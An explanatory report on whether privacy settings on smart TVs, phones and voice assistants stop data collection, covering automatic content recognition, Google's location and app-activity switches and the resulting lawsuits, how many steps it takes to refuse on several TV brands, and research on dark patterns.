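# Whether privacy opt-outs on smart TVs, phones and voice assistants stop data collection

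## How smart devices collect data and what a setting can stop

Smart televisions, smartphones and voice assistants stay connected to their makers' servers and send them data, such as what someone watched, which apps they opened or what they said to a speaker. Most have privacy settings that let the owner refuse some of this collection. It is hard to say whether these settings work, because data collection is a chain of separate events and one setting rarely controls them all. According to *Watching the Watchers*, a Northeastern University study of the American market, 82% of US households have a smart TV that can take snapshots of the screen and report them.

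### Six stages, and where a setting can act

When a household watches a football match on a smart TV, software in the set copies some frames of the picture (sensing) and reduces them to a short code (processing on the device). The set sends the code to a server over the home internet connection (transmission). The company running the server identifies the match and records that the household watched it (storage). It adds the household to a list of sports fans and chooses adverts to suit (use). Then it licenses the record or the list to other firms (sharing).

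Collection, strictly speaking, is the transmission stage, when the device sends data to a company's servers. It is the last point where the owner can intervene without the company's help, and the only stage that an outsider can easily measure.

A privacy setting can stop one stage of data collection or use without affecting the others. *Your Smart TV Knows What You're Watching*, The Markup's guide to the privacy menus of three popular TV platforms, shows how makers split these stages between settings. On Roku sets, one checkbox turns off recognition of the picture and another turns off personalised adverts. Someone who unticks only the advertising box still gets the same number of adverts, chosen without their data, and does not turn off picture recognition. LG has separate switches for recognition, ad tracking and the sale of data to third parties.

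| Control | Stage where it acts | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| Microphone mute button | Sensing | Anything that does not come from the microphone |
| Roku's "Use info from TV inputs", switched off | Transmission, and possibly sensing | Adverts, and the set's other reports to its maker |
| Keeping the television offline | Transmission | Collection by any streaming box plugged into it |
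| Deleting stored history | Storage | New collection from the next minute on |
| Roku's "Personalized ads", switched off | Use | Recognition of the picture |
| LG's "Do Not Sell My Personal Information", switched on | Sharing | LG's own collection and use |

The "possibly" in the second row matters less if the television sends no data. A television could keep sampling its own screen after the owner refuses, and someone monitoring the network would not be able to tell, but the company would not receive the data.

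### How a television recognises a programme

The software in the football example is automatic content recognition (ACR), which samples a television's picture or sound and matches it against a library to identify what is playing. It is usually compared to Shazam, the phone app that names a song from a few seconds of it. *Watching TV with the Second-Party* (Anselmi, Callejo and colleagues, 2024) describes the version in Samsung and LG sets, and *ACR* (Rijo, 2026), an explainer for the advertising trade, covers the commercial side.

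The work begins before anyone turns on a set. An ACR provider takes in broadcast feeds, streaming programmes and adverts, and computes a reference fingerprint for each short stretch of them. After that:

1. Software in the television's operating system samples the picture, the sound or both. Samsung's documentation gives an interval of half a second and LG's a hundredth of a second.
2. The software computes a content fingerprint, a short code that stands in for the sample.
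3. The set sends its fingerprints to a server in batches, along with something that identifies the set.
4. The server looks for the same fingerprint in the library. A hit gives the title and the moment within it.
5. Over weeks the hits build up into a viewing log: a device identifier, an IP address (the number that identifies the home's internet connection), a list of titles and the times they played. The company sorts households into audience segments from that log and sells advertisers access to them.

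In UC Davis' *Your Smart TV is Watching What You Watch*, Yash Vekaria, who worked on the 2024 study, gives an example of the last step: the log might show that a household has American football on in the morning and the news in the afternoon.

A fingerprint lets a server identify the title on screen even if, as makers stress, the picture itself stays at home. Samsung says on its support page about the feature that it "does not record or watch any of the content" on the screen. That may well be accurate, but the same page lists viewing history, time spent on each programme, TV identifiers and the IP address among the things ACR may capture. Anselmi and colleagues add that turning content into a code does not make the data anonymous, and that a person's viewing habits can be enough to identify them. Some providers may also send the snapshots themselves, since *Watching the Watchers* describes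 the upload as snapshots or fingerprints made from them.

Companies can link a log of titles to a household through the identifier sent with it, such as an IP address. The US consumer regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), described this practice at the TV maker Vizio when it settled a case against the company in 2017. Vizio gave its customers' IP addresses to data aggregators, who matched each address with a person or household. Its contracts barred the aggregators from identifying anyone by name but allowed them to add sex, age, income, marital status, household size, education and home ownership to the viewing data. Because the phones and laptops in a home usually share an IP address with the television, advertisers can also use that address to follow the household from one screen to another.

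### Why ACR also covers consoles and laptops

A streaming app's records cover what people watch in that app, but automatic content recognition (ACR) analyses the picture the TV displays, so it can work with any source. The FTC listed cable boxes, streaming devices, DVD players and aerial broadcasts among the inputs that Vizio's software identified. *Why Smart TVs Track What You Watch* (O'Keeffe, 2026), a test of 15 devices for the review site RTINGS, recorded ACR-related traffic from an LG set while it played video from a USB stick and even while it sat idle. The traffic became more frequent and heavier when a PlayStation 5 or a laptop supplied the picture through HDMI, but O'Keeffe could not say why because the traffic was encrypted.

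The exceptions to ACR tracking seem to depend on television makers' business agreements. When Anselmi and colleagues ran Netflix or YouTube as apps on the television itself, ACR traffic fell to a small fraction of its level during an aerial broadcast. When they connected a laptop by HDMI and used it for browsing and YouTube, the traffic was among the heaviest they saw. They suggest the difference may be due to copyright, or to streaming companies wanting to control how their own audiences are measured. An owner's choice between a built-in app and an HDMI device can therefore change how much ACR traffic the television sends, even if no setting changes.

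A family video or a spreadsheet on that laptop should match nothing in the library, but the television still has to send the fingerprint because the matching takes place on the server.

### Wake words, telemetry and advertising IDs

The microphone in a smart speaker is on nearly all the time, but this sensing does not yet count as collection. A small program on the device compares the last moments of sound with the pattern of a wake word, such as "Alexa", and continually discards the sound. When the match is close enough to pass a threshold, the speaker starts sending audio to the company's servers, where larger programs turn speech into text and work out a reply, although some assistants do part of this on the device. A lower threshold helps the speaker detect the wake word in a noisy kitchen but makes it more likely that television dialogue will set it off. A recording triggered by a sound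 other than the wake word is called a false activation, and the people in the room may never notice it. Muting the microphone prevents false activations, but deleting old recordings does not.

Telemetry is the data that phones, televisions and other devices send their makers about their state and use, such as crashes, battery condition, software version, and which features someone opened and when. Makers need some of it to find faults and deliver updates, which is one reason a phone still sends data with every data-sharing setting turned off. Telemetry also makes it harder to check whether a setting works. On a TCL television, O'Keeffe could not distinguish automatic content recognition (ACR) traffic from other background traffic, and withdrawing consent produced no clear change in what the television sent.

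An advertising ID is a resettable number, issued by the operating system, that lets advertisers recognise a device across apps. Resetting it disconnects the device from its old profile, unless a company can link the two through a more stable identifier, such as an email login or IP address. Smart TVs have advertising IDs too. Anselmi and colleagues found that signing out of the account on a TV made no material difference to its ACR traffic. They assume, but have not shown, that ACR relies on the advertising ID, the IP address or both.

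### Why makers want the data

Televisions are cheap partly because manufacturers no longer rely on selling sets for profit. In the first nine months of 2024, Vizio made a gross loss of $13.1 million on hardware revenue of $709.9 million. Its other division, Platform+, which is mostly advertising, made a gross profit of $302.7 million on revenue of $526.0 million. The company still lost $11.4 million after overheads, and would have lost far more without advertising.

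Vizio earned $37.17 a year from each active account, 18% more than a year earlier. At that rate, a TV used for five years brings in about $186 after the sale, compared with very roughly $250 in hardware revenue for each TV Vizio shipped in the third quarter of 2024.

Vizio's results do not show how much of its advertising revenue depends on knowing what people watch. A household that refuses ACR still gets adverts. But ACR "underpins Vizio's ad sales", according to AdExchanger's *Vizio's Profitability Could Be A Boon For Walmart's Ads Business*, and nearly all the leading audience-measurement firms also license Vizio's viewing data. Each refusal therefore probably costs the maker something, though well short of the full $37. This gives makers a motive to make refusal awkward, but it is not evidence that any particular maker has done so.

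Companies have paid billions of dollars for this business. Walmart agreed in February 2024 to buy Vizio for about $2.3 billion, with the stated aim of speeding up the growth of its advertising arm, Walmart Connect (Walmart, 2024). It completed the purchase that December (Walmart, 2024). A retailer that has both viewing logs and purchase records can tell a supplier whether people who saw an advert went on to buy the product. In June 2026 Fox, the American broadcaster, agreed to buy Roku at a valuation of about $22 billion. *Fox to acquire Roku for $22bn* (Advanced Television, 2026) lists Roku's customer data and a direct relationship with more than 100 million streaming households among the things Fox would gain. The deal closed in November (Keys, *Fox Corporation completes $22 billion acquisition of Roku*, 2026).

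O'Keeffe objects to most buyers never being told the terms of the bargain, but not to the bargain itself, since advertising can pay for cheaper hardware.

### Opt-in, opt-out and the four questions

An opt-out control is a setting that stops a practice that otherwise runs by default. Under an opt-in, the practice doesn't start until the user agrees or, in the FTC's words, until people "express their consent affirmatively". If a user never opens the settings menu, the practice runs under an opt-out but not under an opt-in.

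Sources disagree about whether ACR is on by default on the same televisions. Samsung says that ACR runs only if the owner opted in, but Anselmi and colleagues, who tested Samsung and LG sets, call the opted-in state the default at setup. *Automatic content recognition on smart TVs and manufacturers' answers to 17 questions* (anoni.net community, 2026) summarises what manufacturers told the technology site The Verge when it asked them in November 2026. Samsung, LG and Amazon said that ACR is off by default, and Roku said the same of its equivalent feature in the United States. That summer, O'Keeffe had reset an Amazon television to its factory settings and found two controls over viewing and usage data already switched on, though Amazon may not count those as ACR. The distinction matters little to an owner who wants to refuse collection. It would be more useful for them to ask what a new set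 sends if they press only the buttons that setup requires.

Four questions, then, decide whether a privacy setting works:

1. What does the maker promise? The wording of the setting, and of the policy behind it, should show which of the six stages it covers. "Personalised ads off" promises nothing about collection.
2. Can people reach it? A control that takes dozens of clicks to find, or that costs the owner the apps they bought the television for, will protect few of them, however well it works.
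3. Does the device comply? A traffic test can answer this: record everything the device sends with the setting on, record it again with the setting off, and compare. Encryption usually hides the contents but not the destination, timing or volume.
4. Does the company comply? Storage, use and sharing happen on servers that no outsider can record, and they involve data that left the house before the owner refused. Here the evidence comes mainly from regulators and lawsuits, often years late.

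## Working out what a setting promises, with Google's account switches as the test case

Nobody can tell whether a privacy setting works without knowing what its maker promised. A label such as "Personalised ads" is too short to test, but a reader can usually expand it into a full sentence with five parts: from a given date, a given company will not send, store, use or share certain data from a certain source. The description under the switch, the help page and the privacy policy may supply the parts missing from the label. Each part can change the answer:

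- Which company? A television maker's switch binds the maker. The streaming apps on the same set follow their own policies.
- Which data? A promise about recordings may not cover transcripts of them.
- From which source? An account setting may cover only the company's own apps, or every app that contains its code.
- At which stage? A company that promises not to store data can still receive it.
- From when? Many switches act only on new data and leave the old data where it is.

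It helps to write out what a setting promises twice, first as the narrowest claim the words support, which is all an owner can safely rely on, and then as what an ordinary person would understand from a quick reading. The further apart the two versions are, the more misleading the label. The gap can be wide, as two common labels show.

| Label | Ordinary reading | Narrowest promise | Evidence that would show a breach |
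|---|---|---|---|
| "Personalised ads", switched off | The company stops tracking me | From now on, the company will not use data about me to choose adverts | Adverts chosen from my profile, which is hard to prove from outside |
| "Save recordings", switched off | The company does not get my voice | From the next command, the company will not keep the audio once it has dealt with it | Audio still on the server afterwards, which only the company or an investigator could find |

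A traffic test cannot check either promise. A television may keep sending data that its maker no longer uses to choose adverts, as with Roku's advertising checkbox. An assistant that answers from a server must send the audio to that server, so an option not to save recordings, like Amazon's, can only take effect after the audio arrives.

### Location History and the switch behind it

In 2018 Google's Location History was an account setting that stored people's movements and displayed them on a map called the timeline. Google told users on its support page, "With Location History off, the places you go are no longer stored." This statement contains almost every part of the test sentence. The company is Google, the data is places, the stage is storage, and the promise starts when the user turns the setting off. Google named no source, so a reader could fairly assume that it meant all its apps.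 The statement would be false if Google stored even one place after the user turned the setting off.

In August 2018, the Associated Press (AP) found that Google still saved users' locations in many ways after they turned Location History off. The investigation, which appears in full in CBS News' *Google Tracks Your Movements*, began with K. Shankari, a graduate researcher at UC Berkeley. Her Android phone had asked her to rate a shopping trip to the department store Kohl's, although she had turned the setting off. AP's reporters could not recreate exactly what happened to her, but they discovered the tracking while trying. Google stored a snapshot of the user's location when they opened Google Maps. Automatic weather updates on Android phones recorded roughly where the phone was. A search for "chocolate chip cookies" could save the user's precise latitude and longitude to their Google account.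 A Princeton researcher confirmed the findings on several Android devices, and AP saw the same behaviour on several iPhones.

To show how much these scattered records revealed, AP mapped the movements of Gunes Acar, a Princeton postdoctoral researcher who carried an Android phone with Location History off. The map included his train travel on two trips to New York and visits to Central Park, Harlem and the High Line. AP omitted his home address, which was the most frequent marker.

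Google stored these places under another setting, Web & App Activity, which was on by default and whose name doesn't mention location. Turning Location History off kept new movements off the timeline. To stop Google saving the other markers, users also had to turn off Web & App Activity, which meant giving up their saved searches and could make Google's voice assistant less useful. Markers already stored stayed in the account until the user deleted them one at a time or wiped all stored activity.

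Google replied that it provided "clear descriptions" of its tools and robust controls. How far that holds depends on which description a user happened to read:

| Where Google described the effect of turning Location History off | Wording | Accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| Support page | Places "are no longer stored" | No |
| Pop-up on the account's web page | Google might still save places "as part of your activity on other Google services" | Yes |
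| Pop-up on Android | Places "will stop being added to your Location History map" | Yes, but with no mention of other records |
| Pop-up on the iPhone | Google apps cannot store location data "in Location History" | Yes, because they stored it under "My Activity" instead |

Google's defence therefore works for three of the four descriptions if each is read as narrowly as possible, but fails for the support page on any reading. To understand the last three words of the iPhone description, a user would have to know that Google kept location data in two places. Jonathan Mayer, the Princeton computer scientist whose laboratory checked the findings, argued for the ordinary reading, that turning off a setting called Location History should turn off every place where Google keeps a history of locations.

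Some of Google's own staff also found its location settings confusing. Arizona's attorney general sued the company in 2020 under the state's consumer fraud law, and the case made internal emails public. On the day AP published its story, Google held what one employee called an "Oh S—-" meeting about its location tracking, according to KSAT (2020), a Texas broadcaster. *Unsealed Documents* (2020), from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, quotes an employee who found the interface "[d]efinitely confusing from a user point of view". Another wrote that "Location off should mean location off, not except for this case or that case", according to Fox Business' *Google employees shared concerns over location tracking, Arizona lawsuit reveals*. The state chose these quotations while suing Google, and a few engineers' complaints do not prove that the company intended to deceive anyone. They are better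 evidence that the settings were unclear, since customers would probably have been at least as confused as Google's own employees.

Google settled location-tracking claims with 40 states in 2022 and settled with Texas in 2025. It also agreed to pay $62 million to end a class action over location data. The money goes to the plaintiffs' lawyers and outside organisations, and users get nothing. A divided federal appeals court upheld that arrangement in August 2026, accepting that paying every class member was "infeasible", according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Google Privacy Deal With No Class Payouts*.

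### What Google received with Web & App Activity off

In 2018 Google told people who wanted it to stop saving their locations to turn off Web & App Activity as well. The class action *Rodriguez v. Google*, filed in 2020, concerned the data Google continued to collect from people who had turned that setting off.

The setting's main switch covered activity on Google's own sites and apps. A supplementary switch, which worked only while the main one was on, covered Chrome history and "activity from sites, apps, and devices that use Google services". Google invited users, in text above the switches, to choose which settings would save data "in your Google Account".

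Many apps from other companies use Google services without looking as if they do. Google gives developers a free software kit called Firebase, which includes an analytics tool that shows them how people use their apps. An expert for the plaintiffs put that tool in 60% of the top apps. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Google’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) describes how it handled data:

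1. A developer built the kit into an app, for instance a shop's.
2. When someone used the app, the kit sent Google their interactions with adverts and certain identifiers, whether the activity switch was on or off.
3. Google ran what it called a consent check to find out how the person had set the switch.
4. If the switch was off, Google logged the data under an identifier for the device, such as its advertising ID, and left out the number that identifies the person's Google account.
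5. Google could then match an advert that someone had clicked with a later purchase on the same device, which the advertising trade calls conversion tracking. It also gave the developer an analysis of how people used the app.

Google therefore received the data exactly as before and still stored it, though under a different identifier. The switch mainly determined which of the two logs the data went into. Google also continued to use the data for some purposes. It denied using the data to personalise adverts, and said that it kept the two logs apart with encryption and barred staff from joining them.

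Users could not easily discover this. AP could catch Google storing locations because Google showed each user the markers on an account page. Data that Google deliberately kept out of the account would not appear there. A traffic test might have shown an app contacting Google, but not what Google did with the data.

### The argument over "off"

Google's defence ran roughly as follows:

1. The switch controlled what Google saved in a person's Google Account.
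2. Data saved in an account means data tied to the person's identity. The privacy policy treats that separately from information that no longer identifies anyone.
3. With the switch off, Google kept the app data apart from the account and from anything that identified the person.
4. Google therefore did what it had said it would, and users who had read its disclosures had consented to the rest.

The plaintiffs argued that:

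1. Google described the switch as covering activity from apps that use its services.
2. A reasonable person who turns off such a switch expects Google to stop saving that activity.
3. Google went on collecting and saving it, and made money from it.
4. Collecting data after saying that it would not is highly offensive in itself, whatever the data.

The last point was there because California's privacy claims require an intrusion that is "highly offensive" as well as a reasonable expectation of privacy.

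The two sides agreed on most of what happened to the data, and Google did not deny collecting it. Richard Seeborg, the judge in the case, accepted in January 2025 that Google made significant efforts to keep device identifiers apart from account numbers. He also found that Google had the technical means to build detailed marketing profiles of these users from the data, but he saw no evidence that it had done so. That supports much of Google's third premise, though not the claim that the data was impersonal. A California privacy statute counts device identifiers and IP addresses as personal information, and Seeborg thought a reasonable juror might do the same.

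The weakest part of Google's defence was its reading of "in your Google Account". To understand the switch as Google did, a user had to notice those words, know that Google also kept data outside the account, and conclude that the switch did not affect it. Seeborg wrote that Google did not explain this anywhere "with reasonable clarity", and he refused to decide the case in its favour without a trial. He was also unpersuaded by the argument about consent, because if the switch did not affect this data, it was unclear how anyone could refuse, short of not opening a Google account. Google also argued that app developers had obtained consent on its behalf. Seeborg answered that if users had withdrawn their permission from Google, permission from another company would not restore it.

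Participants in a survey commissioned by Google expected turning the switch off to "stop their activity from being saved", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Equitable Relief and Class Decertification* (2026). One Google employee wrote that the wording gave users a "false sense of security" and called it "very deceptive". Another warned in 2019 that Google would need to change the wording to explain that "off" was the same as not being logged in, because Google would still log the data but would not tie it to the account. Internal messages also described Google as "intentionally vague" about the distinction because the truth "could sound alarming to users". Google objected that several of these employees did not know the setting well and were only suggesting improvements. Seeborg thought that reading was possible and left it to the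 jury. Even on Google's account, the emails show that its wording could mislead people who worked there, and the survey evidence did not depend on its staff.

The plaintiffs had a weaker case that the practice was highly offensive. Anibal Rodriguez, the lead plaintiff, testified that it was "[n]ot a big deal" for the retailer Target's app to share his data with Google's analytics service. He objected much more to Google learning about his use of apps for managing sleep apnoea, connecting to his home cameras and looking for work. Google argued that the offence therefore depended on which apps each person used, and could not be judged for millions of people together. The plaintiffs replied that the deception was the same for everyone. Rodriguez said he objected to Google collecting data from any app if he had asked it not to.

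What people can expect "off" to mean depends on whether a service needs their data to work. Someone who opens Google Maps knows that Google needs their position to show where they are, so with Location History off they could only expect Google not to keep it. But a shop's app can sell someone a pair of shoes without telling Google, and many customers will have no idea that the app contains Google's code. The ordinary reading of "off" there is that Google neither receives the information nor keeps it. Google instead separates the activity from the person's account, which has some value because it makes the activity harder to connect with a name. But few people would expect that from a switch that appears to control whether Google saves their activity at all, rather than how Google stores it.

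The exceptions in both Google cases depended on short qualifying phrases, "in Location History" and "in your Google Account". Similar phrases are worth looking for in any setting, including the one that controls activity in Google's Gemini assistant. If a company promises not to keep data in a particular place, a narrow reading of the promise leaves open the possibility that it keeps the data somewhere else.

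### The verdict, and a change of wording

In September 2025, a federal jury in San Francisco found Google liable for invasion of privacy and for intrusion upon seclusion, a similar claim under common law. The jury rejected Google's defence that users had consented and awarded $425,651,947. The case covered about 98 million smartphones used between July 2016 and September 2024, so the award came to about $4 per device, as Fortune (2025) calculated. The plaintiffs had asked for $31.15 billion, or about $318 per device.

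The jury cleared Google under a California law against taking data from a computer without permission. It also found too little proof of "malice, oppression or fraud" to justify punitive damages, according to the legal news service MLex. But to find intrusion, the jurors had to agree that users reasonably expected Google not to collect, save or use the data, which is close to a formal finding on what "off" meant. Bloomberg Government's *Google Hit With $425 Million Jury Verdict in Privacy Trial* reports that the foreperson, Michael Bowman, described the average user as "probably not a reader" but "probably a skimmer". He said the jury had tried to take that user's perspective and thought the consent language should be more obvious.

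The plaintiffs then asked Seeborg to order Google to stop collecting the data, delete what it already held and any algorithms and services built with it, and hand over $2.36 billion in profits. He refused all three requests in January 2026. He found the profit estimate unsupported, partly because the plaintiffs had not shown how much less advertisers would have spent without the data. A Google witness had testified that losing the data would "cripple" Google Analytics, but also that advertisers could turn to other companies' measurement tools.

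Seeborg let the collection continue because Google had changed its description of it after the trial. The US District Court for the Northern District of California held that collecting the data was not illegal in itself, and that Google had broken the law by misdescribing what it did. The top of Google's activity controls page now tells users that, whatever they choose there, Google "can collect and use data that is not associated with your account". Seeborg thought this cured the main problem, because users no longer had to work out the exception for themselves. Google could still profit from the data it had already collected illegally, but in his view the damages had compensated users for that.

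The plaintiffs complained that "can" was vaguer than "will", and that Google had added no new notice specific to the switch. Seeborg replied that no reasonable user would now think the switch stopped the collection. He is right about anyone who reads the sentence, but Bowman's average user skims, and someone who goes straight to the switch could misunderstand it much as before. The correction narrowed Google's promise to fit its practice. It describes the setting more accurately but gives people who turn it off today no more control over this data.

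In late August 2026, Seeborg denied the plaintiffs a new trial and denied Google's motion for judgment in its favour, according to MLex's *Google, plaintiffs denied judgment, new trial in US app-tracking case* (2026). "Google took a shot at trial, and it lost," he said, as quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Refuses To Toss $425M Privacy Verdict Against Google* (2026). That month he also awarded the plaintiffs' lawyers $146.8 million in fees, according to Law360's *'Exemplary Performance' Earns Google Users' Attys $146.8M*. If the fees come out of the award, less than $3 remains for each of the roughly 98 million class members.

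MediaPost's *Google Appeals $425M Privacy Verdict* (2026) reported that Google filed a notice of appeal on 21 September but had not yet set out its arguments. Google may again argue that collecting data without a person's identity attached cannot be highly offensive. Seeborg had just rejected that argument, which is summarised in *Google loses a second bid to overturn the $425 million privacy verdict* (2026) from the trade newsletter Shopifreaks. Google relied on an earlier appeals ruling in favour of Microsoft over similar analytics. If the appeals court accepts the argument, users could lose privacy claims like these even where a company's wording misled them, as long as the company had removed their identities from the data.

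## Finding the setting and counting the steps it takes to refuse

However plainly a maker words its promise, a setting protects only the owners who find it and finish using it. Anyone with the device and a notebook can score how reachable a refusal is:

1. Reset the device to its factory state and set it up by the quickest route, pressing the most prominent button on each screen. Photograph every screen.
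2. Open the settings and write down which data controls are already on.
3. Count the button presses needed to accept a practice, then the presses needed to refuse it.
4. Reset the device again, refuse everything the maker allows an owner to refuse, and list what no longer works.
5. Reset it once more, accept everything, and try to withdraw.

The notes give six scores:

| What to score | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
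|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Off until the owner chooses it by itself | Off, but an "accept all" button turns it on | On once the device is fully set up |
| Presses to refuse after setup | No more than to accept | More, but fewer than ten | Ten or more |
| Name | Makes clear that the set identifies what is on screen | Mentions viewing or usage | Gives no clue |
| Bundling | A question of its own | One box in a list | Part of terms the owner must accept |
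| Features lost | Only those that need the data | Some that do not | The apps |
| Refusing later | A switch in the settings | A separate request to the company | A full reset |

The total is less useful than the lowest scores, because one bad obstacle is enough to make an owner give up.

### Counting the presses

In 2023, The Markup counted the clicks needed to switch off automatic content recognition (ACR) on three television platforms. Roku took 11 to 24 clicks, LG took 27 and Samsung took 10 to 37. LG's instructions have only seven steps, so most of the 27 clicks presumably just moved the highlight between menu items. It therefore makes sense to count clicks rather than menu levels.

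Accepting can take a single press. Consumer Reports' *How to Turn Off Smart TV Snooping Features* found that the setup screen on LG's 2025 sets has a "Select All" option at the bottom. This option turns on the agreements for viewing information, voice information and advertising across devices, along with a feature that identifies actors, songs and products on screen. Samsung also lets a new owner agree to everything at once.

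Opting out fully on an LG TV takes more than switching off ACR. Anselmi and colleagues list at least seven settings that the owner has to change. Turning everything off would leave two of them wrong, because "Limit ad tracking" and "Do not sell my personal information" have to be on. The viewing and voice agreements, content recommendations, AI recommendations and an agreement about marketing messages have to be off.

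The Markup found that only Samsung let owners turn off ACR on a website instead of with the remote, and only if they had linked the television to a Samsung account. Roku offered its advertising and data-sharing choices online, but its ACR control was only on the television. LG owners who wanted to stop data sharing through the company's website had to find and submit the television's operating system and unique hardware identifier.

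Some controls are hard to find even for professional television testers. On a 2025 Samsung set, the menu for voice services stays greyed out until the owner turns on a small microphone switch under the screen. Consumer Reports' tester knew roughly where the switch was and still took ten minutes to find it. Samsung leaves the voice services off by default, so an owner who never finds the switch loses no privacy, but anyone who wants to read the terms has to turn the microphone on first.

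### Names that hide the setting

Owners looking for the ACR setting will rarely find it under that name. Samsung calls it "Viewing Information Services", Vizio "Viewing Data", Roku "Smart TV Experience" and TCL "Interactive Service". Sony calls it "Samba Interactive TV", after the company that supplies the technology. On Hisense sets that run the VIDAA operating system, it is "Enhanced Viewing Service", which sounds like a useful feature.

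Hisense and TCL TVs also have picture settings that openly use ACR to improve image and sound, according to *Testing Smart TV Tracking* (Côté, 2026), an earlier account of the RTINGS tests that O'Keeffe wrote up. One Hisense picture mode is labelled "Enhanced (ACR)". The prompts did not make clear whether the same data could also go to advertisers. An owner who wanted a better picture might agree to advertising use without realising it, or might avoid a harmless feature for fear of doing so.

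Roku put its disclosure in a stranger place, the setup process for the hands-free remote. Its Pro Series television needed an internet connection, a Roku account and acceptance of the terms of use, in which O'Keeffe found no clear explanation of ACR. The first mention came on a screen headed "Voice consent", which linked to Roku's privacy policy. The policy disclosed the collection of viewing data, and the owner had to select "I understand" to continue. Most people would think that screen was about the microphone. Selecting "I understand" does not necessarily turn ACR on, but it lets Roku say that the owner saw a notice about it.

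On the TCL QM8K, anyone who wanted the smart features had to accept a privacy policy that mentioned ACR by other companies. Côté found no separate choice about ACR during setup. The owner had to finish setup and then find "Interactive Service" in the menus.

Grouping consents together during setup "has been an issue since the early days" of connected devices, according to *Automated content recognition technology takes privacy enforcement spotlight*, from the IAPP, the professional association for privacy professionals.

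### What a refusal costs

Owners lose the most by refusing on a Vizio. To use all the advertised features of the model O'Keeffe tested, an owner had to sign in to a Vizio or Walmart account, accept the terms and privacy policy, and agree to share "Activity Data". An owner who declined could use only the HDMI and aerial or cable inputs, with no apps. An owner who agreed and later changed their mind had to reset the whole television. When Consumer Reports set up a Vizio earlier, an account was optional, but skipping the terms also meant losing the apps.

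In its 2017 case against Vizio, the FTC alleged that the company had turned on collection by default and given some customers only a brief notice that they could easily miss. Vizio now asks for consent where the owner will see it, but owners who refuse can't use the streaming services advertised on the box.

Other brands attach smaller or less predictable costs:

- Sony's Bravia 8 II and TCL's QM8K both run Google TV and offered a "basic TV" setup without a Google account, which also meant no smart features. Hisense's U8QG runs the same system, but its owner had to sign in to Google during setup.
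- Amazon's Fire TV has a "Basic Experience" with live television and five large streaming services. The owner still has to accept Amazon's privacy policy.
- On an LG, voice control requires consent to the viewing information agreement. Understanding a spoken command should not depend on a record of what the household watches, so this looks like bundling and not a technical need.

O'Keeffe points out that buyers usually discover these terms only once the television is in their home, when refusing may mean packing it up and taking it back to the shop.

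### "Off by default"

The makers told The Verge that ACR is off by default. This seems to conflict with the setup records because of what each company counts as a default and as ACR.

When Consumer Reports looked at LG's setup in 2025, every optional agreement started switched off. Sony's options also started off, but the owner had to scroll through the whole Bravia privacy policy to reach them. Both companies offered a way to accept everything at once, and if that is the quickest way through setup, options that are off by default can still end up on in most homes. That may be why Anselmi and colleagues described the opted-in state as the default in 2024. Samsung and LG may have changed their consent screens since then, because both reached settlements with Texas in 2026 over how they obtain consent.

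Amazon can truthfully say that automatic content recognition (ACR) is off on a Fire TV that still reports much of what an owner would expect ACR to report. Amazon told Consumer Reports that it does not use ACR to track everything people watch, and that it collects nothing through cable boxes or other companies' devices. But Fire TV records which programmes people watch through an aerial, and how often and how long they use other companies' apps. Consumer Reports found the settings for this data on by default on a Hisense set in 2025. O'Keeffe found the same on an Amazon-made set, which offered no separate choice about them during setup.

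TCL said that users choose during initial setup whether to turn ACR on, which does not match Côté's experience with the QM8K. TCL sells televisions with several operating systems, and its answer may be true of some of the others.

The Verge sent 17 yes-or-no questions to 11 makers of televisions and streaming devices, and seven answered, according to *Automatic content recognition on smart TVs and manufacturers' answers to 17 questions*. Hisense did not reply after five attempts, and Panasonic, Sony and Vizio answered none. Google said that its television system does not use ACR to capture what is on screen, but that television makers may add their own. A Sony owner could be reassured by Google's answer without learning that the set has Samba's software on it.

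### Scores for four brands

The table below shows the procedure's scores for four brands. The scores are approximate because the press counts for Samsung and LG come from The Markup's 2023 test and the rest come from the 2025 and 2026 setup records.

| | Samsung | LG | Amazon Fire TV | Vizio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Presses to refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| Name | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
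| Bundling | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Features lost | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Refusing later | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total out of 12 | 7 | 6 | 5 or 6 | 1 |

Refusing takes about as many steps on a Fire TV as on an LG, but an LG owner patient enough to read the setup screen can refuse before collection starts. A Fire TV sends data from the first day unless the owner knows to open the menu and turn collection off, which can be done without losing any apps.

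The FTC's staff described many of the same faults in a 2022 report on dark patterns, interface designs that steer people to a choice they would not otherwise make. *FTC Renews Focus on Digital Dark Patterns* (2022), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, lists examples including privacy choices that are hard to reach, defaults that maximise collection, and screens that highlight the option to share while greying out the alternative. Other designs give people no way to refuse permanently, or ask repeatedly until they give in. The staff advised companies to avoid defaults that collect or share information in ways people do not expect, according to NAI's *Takeaways for Digital Advertising Businesses from the FTC Staff Report*, written for the online advertising trade. Fire TV's two controls seem to go against that advice, though a staff report is guidance, not a rule.

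### How much design changes the answer

Experiments can separate the effect of a design from what people want, because researchers can show different screens to similar groups. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2019) used this method in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, with an offer of identity-theft protection. Participants believed their own money was at stake, but the researchers took no payments and explained the deception at the end.

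According to slides that Strahilevitz (2022) presented to California's privacy regulator, 11% of the control group accepted the offer when it was shown without dark patterns. Acceptance rose to 26% among people who saw mild dark patterns and 42% among those who saw aggressive ones. Counting participants who quit partway through as refusals lowers those two figures to 25% and 37%. This implies that roughly an eighth of the group shown aggressive dark patterns quit, which is harder to do halfway through setting up a television.

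Luguri and Strahilevitz found that hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked especially well, and that when dark patterns were present, the design mattered more than the price. Roku's voice screen resembles hidden information, and LG's 27 clicks resemble obstruction. The effect may not be the same size for TVs, since sharing viewing data is a different decision from buying a subscription. But people have an obvious reason to resist an unwanted charge, and sharing data has no obvious downside for them, so design is unlikely to matter much less there.

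Cookie banners resemble a television's setup screen because both ask people for permission to track them while they are trying to do something else. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of research on European data protection law, describes experiments on banners with more than 80,000 users. Highlighting or preselecting one option, placing the notice at the lower left of the screen, and offering only two choices each had a relatively large effect on what people chose.

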